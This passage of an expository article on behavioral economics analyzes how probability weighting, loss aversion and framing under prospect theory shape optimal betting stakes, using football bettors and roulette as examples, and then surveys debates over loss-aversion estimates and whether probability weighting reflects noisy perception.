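Epstein and Zin (1990), in *'First-order' risk aversion and the equity premium puzzle*, explain the difference by a kink in the indifference curve, which joins the combinations of a winning and a losing payoff that a person finds equally good. Under smooth expected utility, the curve has no corner where the two payoffs are equal, so a person judges a tiny bet almost entirely by its expected profit. Under probability weighting, the curve has a corner there, because the better payoff gets the weight w(p) and the two payoffs swap roles at that point. A concave utility function can have kinks too, but only at isolated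 levels of wealth, whereas weighting puts a corner at every level.

First-order risk aversion could explain why some people hold only safe assets although stocks have a higher expected return, and why some buy full insurance at more than its fair price. Epstein and Zin cite Karl Borch's claim that there is evidence of such insurance purchases. They concede that transaction costs could explain why people hold too few kinds of assets. Their stock market model with first-order risk aversion explained part of the gap between the returns on American stocks and debt from 1889 to 1978. The gap was about 6 percentage points a year, and the model could produce 1.6 points with a plausible interest rate.

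### The football bettors

Gabbay and colleagues used b = 0.7 and γ = 0.6 as values typical of the experimental literature and did not estimate them from their own bettors. The bettors were football fans recruited online and screened with a quiz on teams and players. For each of six National Football League games between December 2014 and February 2015, the fans picked a team against the point spread and staked a whole-dollar amount from $0 to $7 on it. The spread is the bookmakers' forecast of the favorite's winning margin. A bet on the favorite wins only if the favorite beats that margin, so an even-money bet on either side is roughly fair.

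Gabbay and colleagues give two reasons for treating every outcome as a gain. The fans had no time to get used to having the $7, and all the money went to a charity for wounded veterans, so any sum raised was a gain. The wording of the question supports this treatment, because it listed what the charity would get for each stake, such as $10 if the fan was right and $4 if she was wrong, and did not mention a $3 loss. But the fan also had to suppose she had a bonus and say how much of it she would "wager", which could lead some people to take the $7 as their starting point.

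With probability weighting, a bettor who first stakes the full $7 at p = 0.9 must satisfy 7 = (ln 0.7 + 0.6·ln 9)/(2θ), so θ falls from 0.157 to about 0.069. The last column of the table keeps θ at 0.157 to show the effect of the weights alone.

| p | w(p) | Expected utility, θ = 0.157 | Weighted, θ = 0.069 | Weighted, θ = 0.157 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.472 | $1.29 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.7 | 0.538 | $2.70 | $1.10 | $0.48 |
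| 0.8 | 0.617 | $4.42 | $3.46 | $1.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.723 | $7.00 | $7.00 | $3.06 |

With θ unchanged, probability weighting cuts the stake at p = 0.9 by more than half, and the bettor would not stake everything until her chance of winning reached 98.6%. If θ is instead set to match the $7 stake, the two theories agree at p = 0.9 and differ most for modest favorites. The weighted bettor raises her stake from nothing to everything between p = 0.644 and p = 0.9, while the expected-utility bettor starts betting at p = 0.5. If stakes must be whole dollars, the weighted bettor needs about a 67% chance of winning before staking $1 is better than staking nothing.

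The lower θ also weakens Rabin's objection, at least for this bettor. The weighted bettor would risk her whole $7 on a coin flip if the prize were about $31, whereas the expected-utility bettor would not risk even $4.42 for any prize. Part of the weighted bettor's caution over an even-money bet comes from the decision weights, so her utility function can curve less sharply over a few dollars. Her utility still has a ceiling, so she would not risk more than about $7.72 on a coin flip for any prize.

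The result is sensitive to the calibration point. Gabbay and colleagues used the mean-variance formula without decision weights to fit their models of group discussion, and found that a full stake at p = 0.7 or 0.71 worked best. With b = 0.7 and γ = 0.6, a person who first stakes everything at p = 0.7 must have a θ of about 0.011. She would go from betting nothing to betting her whole bonus as her chance of winning rose by less than six percentage points.

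### When stakes accelerate

Gabbay and colleagues wanted the stake to rise increasingly fast with the probability because they were studying why groups often take more risk after a discussion. On the weighted curve with θ = 0.069, stakes of $1, $4 and $7 correspond to chances of about 69%, 82% and 90%, so the $4 bettor's estimate is closer to the $7 bettor's than to the $1 bettor's. If fans argue about probabilities and not about dollars, the two who bet more should agree first and then bring the third to a higher stake. In 104 groups of three who backed the favorite, the average stake rose by $1.44 after discussion. In 56 groups who backed the underdog, it rose by only 19 cents, which could easily be chance. Gabbay and colleagues attribute the difference to fans discussing who would win the game instead of who would beat the spread. Exponential utility produces accelerating stakes with or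 without decision weights, so these results do not favor either theory.

Their proof of acceleration under prospect theory assumes that the weighting curve is convex wherever w(p) is at least one-half. They argue that a curve below the diagonal must get steeper to meet it again at certainty, but this shows only that the curve is steeper than the diagonal on average from that point to certainty, not that it is convex throughout. The assumption is still realistic. *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function* tested for convexity with series of choices that differ only in a shared outcome, a method that does not depend on the form of the value function, and found that the curve was concave for probabilities below about 0.40 and convex above.

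With the log-odds form the assumption is unnecessary. Differentiating the even-money stake twice gives

γ(2p − 1) / [2θ·p²(1 − p)²],

which is positive whenever p is above 1/2. Elevation drops out, and sensitivity only changes the scale. With b = 1 and γ = 2, for example, the weighting curve is concave at p = 0.8, contrary to their assumption, yet the stake still accelerates. Their own proof remains useful for other weighting formulas. It covers Prelec's one-parameter curve, which is convex everywhere above 1/e.

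Both arguments still depend on exponential utility, so the earlier objection to calling accelerating stakes "quite general" applies here too. With power utility and no money besides the $7, the even-money stake is

s = 7·tanh[(ln b + γ·ln(p/(1 − p)))/(2ρ)],

or zero if this is negative. If b = 1, only the ratio ρ/γ matters, and the earlier results for ρ carry over to this ratio. Above p = 1/2 the stake is convex in p if ρ exceeds γ, straight if they are equal, and concave if ρ is smaller.

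A bettor with ρ = 0.6 and γ = 0.6 therefore stakes 7·(2p − 1), as the Kelly rule prescribes, even though her utility isn't logarithmic and she distorts probabilities. With ρ = 0.3 and the same γ, her stakes match those of an expected-utility maximizer with ρ = 0.5, which level off as p rises. But low sensitivity makes stakes more likely to accelerate. With ρ = 0.8, for example, stakes level off under expected utility theory but accelerate if γ is 0.6.

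Pessimism complicates the rule. With any power utility, the stake is convex in p as long as the staked fraction of the $7 is below (ρ/γ)·(2p − 1). At the edge of the no-bet range, that fraction is zero and 2p − 1 is already positive, so the stake always accelerates at first. With b = 0.7, γ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, it accelerates until p reaches about 0.84, then rises more slowly.

Gabbay and colleagues chose exponential utility because the slope of a power function becomes infinite as wealth approaches zero, and their bettors could end with nothing. Under power utility, a bettor who counts only the $7 bonus should never stake all of it. Yet 82 of the 160 groups they analyzed included one fan who initially staked nothing and another who staked the full $7. This is a reasonable argument against power utility applied to the bonus alone, but it does not establish the exponential form, because a fan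 who also counts her other money could stake the whole bonus under many utility functions.

### Long shots, and bets between people who agree

At long odds the same weights make the bettor more willing to bet. A bet is fair if its net odds are (1 − p)/p, and an expected-utility maximizer with a concave utility function never takes a fair bet. The weighted bettor takes one whenever w(p) is greater than p. With b = 0.7 and γ = 0.6, this happens when p is below 0.29, which corresponds to fair odds longer than about 2.4 to 1. A bet with a 10% chance of winning is fair at 9 to 1, and with θ = 0.069 she stakes 76 cents on it. She would still stake a few cents at those odds if the chance were 5%, although she would lose half her stake on average.

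The students Tversky and Kahneman tested had similar preferences. When the chance of a gain was 10% or less, 78% of their choices were risk-seeking, meaning that the student valued the gamble above its expected payoff. When the chance was 50% or more, 88% of their choices were risk-averse.

Beissner and colleagues show how such tastes can create bets in a market where expected utility theory predicts none. Their model has a fixed total of wealth and any number of risk-averse people who agree on every probability. If they all maximize expected utility, a bet between any two only adds risk, since one person's gain is the other's loss and neither expects a profit. Every efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without someone else losing, then gives each person the same amount whatever happens. Beissner and colleagues then replace one person with someone who weights probabilities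 as prospect theory does for gains. If her weighting curve is an inverse S, the efficient outcomes include bets, even though everyone still agrees on the probabilities.

For example, the $7 bettor and a neighbor might agree that an outsider has a 10% chance of winning. She gives that chance a weight of 0.158, so she will back the outsider at any net odds above about 5.3 to 1. The neighbor maximizes expected utility and will take the other side of a small enough bet at any odds below 9 to 1. At 7 to 1, both prefer betting to not betting. By her own probabilities, she loses an average of 20 cents per dollar staked, and the neighbor accepts a small risk to gain that amount on average.

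In the model, the efficient bets have this long-shot form. With exponential utility and a Prelec curve with α = 0.8, the person who weights probabilities has about a 90% chance of receiving a fixed amount, and otherwise receives larger, varying sums. The other people are in effect selling her lottery tickets. A more strongly curved inverse S raises the probability of the fixed amount, so she bets on rarer events, but people see more total benefit in the bets. With an S-shaped curve (α above 1), she sells the long shots instead.

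If the weighting curve is convex throughout, nobody bets, as originally predicted. Such a person is pessimistic about every chance of a better outcome, including small ones, so she has a no-bet range but isn't drawn to long shots. This limits how widely the result applies, because convex curves are common. Rablen cites an experiment by Qiu and Steiger in which 83 of 124 subjects had one, although most studies find an inverse S.

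Weighting can also prevent bets that expected utility theory predicts. Suppose one fan gives the favorite a 60% chance of beating the spread and another gives it 40%. As expected-utility maximizers, they would bet against each other at even money. If both have b = 0.7 and γ = 0.6, neither will bet, because both probabilities lie inside the no-bet range.

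## Prospect theory when a lost bet counts as a loss

In a mixed frame, the bettor counts a lost $3 bet as a $3 loss instead of a $4 gain, so loss aversion makes every bet less attractive. The frame also changes how a bet's value depends on its size, so for many bets the best stake becomes either nothing or everything she has.

### The stake formula

Exponential value functions again give a simple formula. Let a gain of x dollars have the value (1 − e^(−αx))/α, and a loss of x dollars the value −λ(1 − e^(−βx))/β. The curvatures α and β set how quickly her sensitivity to gains and losses fades, and a very small loss weighs λ times as much as an equal gain. If w⁺ stands for the weight of winning, w⁺(p), and w⁻ for the weight of losing, w⁻(1 − p), the value of the bet is

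V(s) = w⁺·(1 − e^(−αos))/α − λ·w⁻·(1 − e^(−βs))/β.

Staking one more dollar adds w⁺·o·e^(−αos) and costs λ·w⁻·e^(−βs). The two are equal at

s* = ln(w⁺·o/(λ·w⁻)) / (αo − β).

In the gains frame the denominator was θ(1 + o), which is always positive. The minus sign here comes from diminishing sensitivity to losses. As the stake grows, each further dollar she could win or lose matters less to her. If αo is greater than β, the benefit of staking another dollar shrinks faster than the harm, and s* is the best stake. If αo is less than β, the harm shrinks faster, so a positive s* is the worst stake and she does best with either the smallest or the largest possible stake.

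### All or nothing at even money

Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates of curvature were the same for gains and losses. With α = β and even money, the value of the bet simplifies to

V(s) = (w⁺ − λ·w⁻)·(1 − e^(−αs))/α.

The stake appears only in the second factor, which always rises with s, so she should stake everything if w⁺ is greater than λ·w⁻ and nothing if it is smaller. The result holds for any value function that has the same shape for gains and losses, because the pleasure of winning s dollars is then proportional to the pain of losing them.

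With the 1992 estimates (λ = 2.25, and sensitivities of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses), she switches from staking nothing to staking all $7 at a probability of about 0.79. Loss aversion alone would put the switch at λ/(1 + λ), or 0.69, and the decision weights raise it further. Since the same calculation applies to the other team, she bets on neither side when p is between about 0.21 and 0.79, a range twice as wide as in the gains frame.

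Nothing in the formula limits the stake to $7. It predicts that if she could bet her savings on the same terms, she would add them to the stake at p = 0.80, accepting a 20% chance of losing everything. Expected utility theory has the same defect when the utility function is linear, and Bernoulli fixed it by making the function curved. Curvature does not help in the mixed frame because it affects both sides of the bet equally.

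She stakes moderate amounts at even money only if her value function curves more for gains than for losses. Suppose p = 0.9 is the lowest probability at which she stakes the full $7. With the 1992 weights and λ, α − β must then be about 0.089 per dollar, and she stakes 55 cents at p = 0.8 and $3.31 at p = 0.85. Even if her value function is a straight line for losses, it must curve a lot for gains over this small sum, so that the seventh dollar she wins adds only about 59% as much value as the first.

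### Odds-on bets and long shots

Bettors call a bet odds-on if the possible profit is smaller than the stake, so that o is below 1. With equal curvature, αo is then below β, and the best stake is again either zero or the maximum. Suppose α = β = 0.05, the net odds are 0.5 and the chance of winning is 90%, which makes the bet very good by its expected profit. With the 1992 weights and λ, a bettor in the mixed frame would rather stake nothing than $3, and the worst stake is $2.92. But from about $6.07 upward, betting is better than not betting, so she stakes the whole $7. Losing $7 feels less than seven times as bad as losing $1, and her sensitivity to the smaller winnings fades less as the stake grows.

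Long odds make αo larger than β, so the formula gives moderate stakes. A single number on an American roulette wheel pays 35 to 1 and wins with probability 1/38. The 1992 weighting curve gives this chance a weight of 0.094, over three times the probability. With λ = 2.25 and α = β = 0.001, the best stake is $14.33. This bet loses 75 cents on average but has a small chance of winning about $500. The stake is inversely proportional to the curvature, so with α = β = 0.05 it is 29 cents.

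She can do better still by covering more than one outcome. Peel's *Wagering on more than one Outcome in an Event* compares two ways to stake $1 on a European roulette wheel, which has 37 numbers. The first puts the whole dollar on number 20, and the second puts 50 cents there and 50 cents on the even numbers, so that the player wins $18 if 20 comes up and breaks even on any other even number. The second bet has about 7% more value under the 1992 parameters, although the house takes the same share of both. It roughly halves the prize but cuts the chance of a loss from 36/37 to 19/37.

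### Why power value functions do not settle the stake

Tversky and Kahneman used power functions instead of exponential ones. A gain of x is worth x^a and a loss of x is worth −λx^b, and their median estimate was 0.88 for both exponents. Power functions are still the usual choice. Balcombe and Fraser (2025) report in *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical bayesian methods* that almost 60% of the loss-aversion estimates in a large review are based on them. However, power functions work badly for finding optimal stakes, whether or not the exponents are equal.

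If they are equal, the value of a bet is

V(s) = s^a·(w⁺·o^a − λ·w⁻),

and the choice is all or nothing at any odds, not just at even money. For a $1 bet on one European roulette number, Peel calculates a value of 0.161. Since this is positive, a larger bet is always better, and the player should put her entire wealth on number 20. Researchers who use these functions to study gambling therefore have to choose the size of the bet themselves.

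If the exponent for gains is smaller, the gain term dominates at tiny stakes, because s^a shrinks more slowly than s^b as s approaches zero. The bettor then wants to stake at least a small amount on every bet, however unfair. Peel credits this point to Köbberling and Wakker (2005), in *An Index of Loss Aversion*. In *Gambling and nonexpected utility*, Law and Peel (2007) describe it as a contradiction within the theory, since loss aversion fails at small stakes with power functions, so these functions cannot give an optimal model of gambling. Even a slight difference between the exponents causes problems. With 0.88 for gains and 0.89 for losses, the best even-money stake is about 60 cents at p = 0.79 and $44 at p = 0.80, while on a fair coin it is positive but far smaller than the value of any coin. If the exponent for gains is larger, gains dominate at large stakes instead, and there is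 no upper limit to what the bettor wants to stake.

Unequal exponents also make λ depend on the currency unit. Suppose the exponents are 0.7 for gains and 0.9 for losses, and λ is 2.25 when amounts are in dollars. Expressing the same preferences in cents multiplies λ by 100^(−0.2), which gives 0.90. Judged by λ, the same person is strongly loss averse in dollars and slightly gain seeking in cents. Köbberling and Wakker's index avoids this problem because it is the ratio of the value function's slope just below the reference point to its slope just above. For exponential functions scaled as above, the index equals λ.

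The defect of exponential functions is that they level off. With the 1992 weights, λ = 2.25 and α = β = 0.001, no prize would induce the bettor to risk more than $531 on a coin flip, or more than about $48 on a single roulette number. In *Cumulative prospect theory and gambling*, Cain, Law and Peel (2005) compare such refusals of unlimited gains to the absurdities Rabin found in expected utility theory.

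Choice data do not clearly favor either form. The power function did better in three of the four comparisons that Balcombe and Fraser review, though two of those three used the same data. In the fourth, which had no bets mixing gains with losses, exponential and logarithmic functions did better. In experiments with fixed gambles, subjects never choose how much to bet, so a function can fit their choices well and still imply impossible stakes.

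### Betting on favorites

According to prospect theory, people take unfair bets on long shots because they overweight small probabilities. But people also back favorites at unfair odds, and the theory's usual parameters make those bets less attractive, since they imply both underweighting of high probabilities and loss aversion.

Peel and Law (2007), in *Betting on odds on Favorites as an Optimal Choice*, explain these bets only by the curvature of the value function, which behaves like a power function with exponent n for small amounts but levels off for large ones. A bettor backs a favorite if w⁺·o^n is greater than λ·w⁻. When n is small, a gain of $1 is worth nearly as much as a gain of several dollars, so the bettor values even the small profit on an odds-on bet highly.

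Their example is a player who spreads her stake evenly over 35 of the 38 numbers on an American wheel. If she stakes $35, she has a 92% chance of winning $1 and an 8% chance of losing all $35. With n = 0.25, winning 1/35 of the stake has 41% of the value of winning the whole stake. This makes the bet attractive with λ = 2 and no probability weighting. With n = 0.88, the figure is only 4%, and she refuses the bet. Adding the 1992 weights to the n = 0.25 case leaves the bet barely attractive.

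Peel and Law defend such low exponents by citing other experiments, including estimates of 0.225 by Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho and 0.19 by Stott. However, an exponent of 0.25 without probability weighting implies that an even chance of winning $100 is worth at most $6.25 to the bettor, whereas the median value among Tversky and Kahneman's students was $36. Some people may be that cautious about gains, but they are unlikely to be typical of those who back favorites.

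Cain and colleagues propose a different explanation, in which loss aversion is weaker for small stakes and people distort the probabilities of losses more than those of gains. However, the weighting curve for losses in the 1992 estimates was straighter than the curve for gains, which suggests that people distort the probabilities of losses less.

### Ruinous wagers

The 35-number bet also shows what goes wrong when the value function for losses levels off. In *Loss Aversion and Ruinous Optimal Wagers in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Peel and Law use exponential functions with α = 0.0011 and β = 0.001, together with the 1992 weights. The player likes a $12 bet on a single number, close to the $13 that the stake formula gives. She dislikes spreading a small or moderate sum over 35 numbers. But the value of the spread bet turns positive above $21,553, and she prefers it to the $12 bet above $22,238.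 Its value then keeps rising with the stake until she has bet all her wealth.

At a total stake of $35,000, she has a 92% chance of winning $1,000 and an 8% chance of losing the $35,000, for an average loss of $1,842. By their formula, this bet has about 16 times the value of the $12 bet (Peel and Law put it at 35 times). This is because, with β = 0.001, a loss of $5,000 feels more than 99% as bad to her as any loss can. Losing another $30,000 hardly matters to her, while winning $1,000 instead of $100 still matters a great deal. Probability weighting doesn't explain the bet's high value, because it makes the bet less attractive to her. If she used the true probabilities, the bet would have over three times as much value.

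Loss aversion as Kahneman and Tversky originally defined it does not prevent the bet, because it requires only that a person refuse an even chance of winning or losing the same amount. The roulette player would turn down every such bet and still gamble away her house. In *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026) distinguish several definitions of loss aversion. William Neilson's is stricter than the original and rules out every fair bet around the reference point, including those with a likely small gain and an unlikely large loss. Vaidanis and Kountouris show that a value function for losses that levels off cannot satisfy this stricter definition.

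Papers scale their exponential functions differently, which matters for reproducing these results. Peel and Law do not divide theirs by α and β, and they report loss aversion as 2.475. This is the ratio of the disutility of a loss to the utility of an equal gain when both amounts are very large. For very small amounts the ratio is 2.475 × 0.001/0.0011, or 2.25. Putting 2.475 instead of 2.25 into the stake formula above would give a stake of about $10 on the single number instead of $13. The two ratios are the same when α and β are equal.

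Kahneman suggested in 2003 that people become averse to risk again when a loss would nearly ruin them. Peel and Law reply that this would stop a person from betting everything but not from betting half of it. They instead add a term proportional to the stake to the value function for losses, so that the value of losses no longer levels off. The value of gains still does, so loss aversion increases without limit as the stake grows. The best single-number bet remains about $12, and the model no longer predicts a ruinous bet.

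The added term can be very small. If its slope is a little over 1% of the initial slope for losses, the 35-number bet is worse than not betting, whatever the stake. Loss aversion would then be about 3.5 at $35,000 and 5.5 at $100,000.

There is little evidence for this pattern beyond the fact that wealthy people do not make such bets. Peel and Law acknowledge that experimental estimates of loss aversion, typically between 0.7 and 5, come from fairly small gains and losses, and that no experiment has measured it for very large ones. They also quote a thought experiment from Kahneman's 2011 book, in which he asks readers what gain would make up for a possible loss of $500, and then $2,000, on a coin toss. Kahneman expected most readers to find that their loss aversion rises somewhat with the stakes, and thought it might be infinite for a ruinous loss. This is plausible, but it relies on introspection,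 and a value function that curves the other way for large losses could produce the same refusals.

### How large is loss aversion?

Researchers still widely use 2.25, the median for Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students, whose choices had no effect on what they were paid. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), the largest review so far, covers 607 estimates from 150 articles. It puts the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean is between 1.820 and 2.102. By that estimate, 2.25 is somewhat too high, but loss aversion is still strong.

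Individuals differ widely around the average. An earlier version of the review, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), includes 85 cases that reported both the mean and the median across individuals. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, because a few very loss-averse people pull the means up. Differences in study design, such as the type of subjects or the choice of value function, explained only about 14% of the variation between estimates.

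Brown and colleagues also looked for publication bias. Unpublished papers reported values of λ about 0.27 lower than published ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the most precise estimates were close to 1, which might suggest that journals had favored imprecise studies with large effects, but Brown and colleagues considered this unlikely. Since λ cannot fall below zero, low estimates tend to have small standard errors even without publication bias.

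Other estimates are much lower. Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart fitted the same model to the raw data of 17 articles and found an average λ of 1.31. In 2025, Eldad Yechiam and Dana Zeif reanalyzed the data that Brown and colleagues had collected. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.07, no longer significantly different from 1, for lotteries whose gains and losses covered the same range of sizes and did not appear in order.

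The dispute is largely about how experimenters choose the bets. If many of the coin flips offer a gain larger than the loss and few have a loss larger than the gain, the experiment can record strong loss aversion but hardly any gain seeking. *Loss Aversion Using A Symmetric Scale*, a 2023 SOEP survey module, argues that the standard scale is biased in this way and more likely to exaggerate loss aversion than to understate it. Walasek and Stewart had gone further in 2015, reporting that loss aversion could vanish or reverse depending on the range of gains and losses people had seen. *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart* attributes this result to comparing groups that had faced different lotteries. The effect disappeared when the analysis used only the lotteries the groups had in common. So the range of bets may bias the measurement of λ without changing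 how people feel about losses.

At even money with equal curvature, λ determines the probability at which the bettor switches from betting nothing to betting everything. The table gives this probability for each estimate.

| Source of the estimate | λ | Switch without probability weighting | Switch with the 1992 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.955 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
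| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | 1.31 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because an estimate of λ depends on the decision weights used with it. A person who accepts an even chance of losing $100 only if she could otherwise win at least $200 has a λ of 2 if value is linear and gains and losses have equal weights. The 1992 curves give a 50% chance a weight of 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses, which lowers her λ to about 1.85. The weights then explain part of her reluctance, so combining them with a λ of 2 would count that part twice and overstate her caution.

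Estimates for small sums are the most relevant to a $7 bet, and in some of them gains outweigh losses of the same size. Peel and Law cite a 2007 study by Fieke Harinck and colleagues that found this. Balcombe and Fraser modified the power value function near zero to allow people to seek risk in small mixed bets and avoid it in large ones, and the modified function described their subjects' choices better. If λ were 0.7 for sums up to $7, a bettor with the 1992 weights would stake her whole bonus on a fair coin. At any probability she would want to back at least one of the two sides, so there would be no no-bet range.

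### Which frame fits a bonus just received?

The estimates of λ cannot be used to answer this question, because the researchers who make them generally assume a reference point. In about three-quarters of the estimates that Brown and colleagues examined, the reference point was zero. In around 12% it was the status quo, and in 3% it was what the person expected. Vaidanis and Kountouris allow any of these, as well as the amount of money that would satisfy the bettor.

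The Rotterdam students were warier of gambles that put promised money at risk, which suggests that people quickly start to see new money as their own. Employers have tried to use this by describing a bonus as money workers already have and could lose. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Loss aversion*, this wording raised productivity in one factory by about 1% more than the bonus alone. In a school experiment, teachers received the money in advance and had to return it if their students did poorly, which helped in the first year but not in the second. These effects show that the mixed frame is possible for a bonus, but they are too small and inconsistent to make it the default.

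The gains frame is more plausible for the football fans, who were betting an imagined bonus for charity. Someone holding seven dollar bills who must give three back if her team fails is more likely to feel a loss.

She may also take a reference point between the two frames. Suppose she would be content to go home with $5. If she loses a bet of up to $2, she still has at least $5, so she treats both outcomes as gains. Only the part of a stake above $2 exposes her to a loss. With the 1992 weights and λ, and value otherwise linear, she stakes nothing at even money until p reaches about 0.65, exactly $2 from there to about 0.79, and the whole $7 above that. A moderate stake is therefore possible without curvature, but it depends on the sum she would be content with, and it stays the same over a wide range of probabilities.

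## The view that probability weighting is noise and not preference

In prospect theory, a decision weight of 0.72 for a 90% chance describes how a person values gambles. Some economists think it reflects her imprecise grasp of the numbers instead. In their view, she reads "90%", forms a rough impression that a win is very likely, and adjusts it toward the chances she usually meets. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) take this idea furthest in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, where they assume that with small sums she wants as much money as possible on average, so her utility is linear and she has no loss aversion.

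### From noise to the weighting curve

Suppose a gamble has log odds ℓ = ln(p/(1 − p)), and the person's impression of it, r, varies normally around ℓ with variance ν². In her experience, the log odds of gambles vary normally around a mean μ with variance σ². Combining the impression with her experience by Bayes' rule, her best estimate of the log odds is

γ·r + (1 − γ)·μ, where γ = σ²/(σ² + ν²).

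Her impressions are right on average, so her estimates average γ·ℓ + (1 − γ)·μ. Converting this from log odds to odds gives

b·(p/(1 − p))^γ, with b = e^((1−γ)μ).

This is the log-odds form of the weighting curve. Sensitivity, γ, is now the share of the variation in her impressions that comes from real differences between gambles. Elevation, b, depends on the chances she is used to.

The values used for the football bettors, b = 0.7 and γ = 0.6, imply that the noise variance is two-thirds of the variance of the gambles. They also imply that μ is −0.89, which corresponds to a 29% chance, the point where the weighting curve crosses the diagonal. A person with these values shifts her estimate of every chance toward 29%. Her apparent pessimism comes from her experience that most gambles lose.

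Khaw and colleagues use log odds because people tell 5% from 10% more easily than 40% from 45%. Their model differs slightly from this derivation because it assumes that all log odds within a range are equally common, which fits the gambles in their experiment better than a normal distribution does. Their bidder also uses the average of the probabilities she considers possible, which is closer to one-half than the estimate above. If σ is 1.5, an impression of 90% leads to an estimate of about 70% instead of 72%. The log-odds form is therefore an approximation even if the theory is right. Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) lists rival proposals, including a bias away from the ends of the response scale.

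### Bids that depend on the size of the prize

Khaw and colleagues asked 28 Columbia University students to bid for gambles that paid a prize with a stated probability and otherwise nothing. They used 11 probabilities between 5% and 95% and five prizes from $5.55 to $22.20, and offered each combination both as a gain and as a loss. Each student saw every gamble in her set eight times, in random order, so the researchers could also measure how much her bids for the same gamble varied.

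When the chance of a gain was 10% or less, the typical bid was above the expected payoff, and when it was 30% or more, the typical bid was mostly below. At 20%, students overbid for small prizes and underbid for large ones. At almost every probability, the bid became a smaller fraction of the expected payoff as the prize grew, most strongly when the chance was small.

The explanation is that people also perceive the prize imprecisely and shift their estimate toward the prizes they are used to, so doubling the prize less than doubles their bid. Khaw and colleagues assume that people pay less attention to a prize they are unlikely to receive, which makes the effect larger for long shots. The students' bids for the same gamble also varied most when the chance of winning was small, as the model predicts.

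The noise model has three free parameters, not counting those that describe the gambles. On a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, it scores better than every purely descriptive model it was compared with. One of those models has 69 parameters and fits the bids more closely, but not by enough to offset the penalty.

The effect of the prize contradicts prospect theory with a power value function, in which the certainty equivalent is a fixed fraction of the prize. With an exponential value function, the theory predicts the same pattern without any noise. If α = 0.05, quadrupling the prize from $5.55 to $22.20 lowers the certainty equivalent, as a fraction of the prize, by 29% when the decision weight is 0.1 and by 6% when it is 0.9.

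Comparing bids with choices gives stronger evidence. In an earlier experiment, Khaw and colleagues had people choose between a gamble and a sure sum, and multiplying both amounts by the same factor made little difference to their choices. The noise model allows for this because people misread the sure sum in the same way as the prize. A theory that gives each gamble one fixed value cannot explain why the size of the prize affects bids but has little effect on choices.

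### Does sensitivity change with conditions?

If γ reflects noise, it should rise when people get clearer information. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber tested this by asking people how certain they were about their own valuations, a measure they call cognitive uncertainty. According to Khaw and colleagues, the less certain people were, the more their valuations departed from the expected payoff. This held for both gains and losses, whether likely or unlikely. Harder-to-grasp descriptions of the probabilities also increased the departures. This second result is more informative because unsure people may differ from confident ones in other ways.

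Enke and Graeber's theory differs in form from the log-odds curve. Frydman and Jin (2023), in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, describe its weights as a straight line, compressed toward a default value. The two versions make quite different predictions for near-certain bets. If people move 40% of the way toward one-half, for example, a 99% chance gets a weight of 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the log-odds form with b = 1 and γ = 0.6.

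According to Khaw and colleagues, Ryan Oprea and Ferdinand Vieider instead improved the information by letting people watch several draws from a gamble before valuing it, and the valuations moved closer to the expected payoff. The derivation gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. If σ = 1.5 and γ = 0.6 for an 80% chance, ten draws that the person takes in accurately would raise γ to about 0.84.

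Frydman and Jin changed the probabilities that people were used to. One group mostly saw chances near the middle of the scale and another mostly saw extreme ones, so after 15 rounds they expected different probabilities for the next gamble. Both groups then valued gambles for a $25 prize. When the chance of winning was in the middle range, one more percentage point raised valuations by 30 cents in the group used to middle chances and by 18 cents in the other. Since a percentage point is worth 25 cents in expected payoff, the first group responded too strongly to the probability, whereas a fixed inverse-S curve implies that people respond too weakly in that range.

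This is good evidence against a fixed weighting function, but it also contradicts the simple formula for γ. People who are used to extreme chances have a larger σ², so their γ should be closer to 1, yet they responded less. Frydman and Jin attribute this to the noise adapting as well. People learn to distinguish more precisely between probabilities they expect to meet often, and in exchange become less precise elsewhere. Neuroscientists call this efficient coding. Sensitivity then varies along the probability scale, so a single γ can only describe an average.

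### The same valuations without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested the noise view by removing the risk. Subjects valued sets of 100 imaginary boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. In the first version, the payment was the content of one random box, so subjects had a 90% chance of $25. In the second, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the payment was the average of all 100 boxes, or $22.50 for certain. Risk aversion and probability weighting have no role in valuing the mirror, so anyone who values it at anything other than $22.50 is making a mistake.

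The 184 people in the main experiment made such mistakes in the direction that prospect theory predicts for gambles. They overvalued mirrors of small chances of a gain, undervalued mirrors of large ones, and did the reverse for losses. On average, these errors were 97% as large as for the gambles. A similar comparison for loss aversion gave 80%. People whose valuations of gambles departed further in these directions tended to make larger errors on mirrors (the correlation was 0.62). Only 14% of the subjects showed the pattern for gambles but not for mirrors.

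Using four boxes instead of 100 changed little, so difficult arithmetic was not the cause. In a version with university students and five times the payment, the pattern was weaker for both gambles and mirrors. It was weaker still for mirrors, at 82% of its strength for gambles, and loss aversion fell to 54%. Oprea concludes that people use rough shortcuts for anything tedious to evaluate, but does not deny that they have real preferences about risk.

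### The dispute over Oprea's experiment

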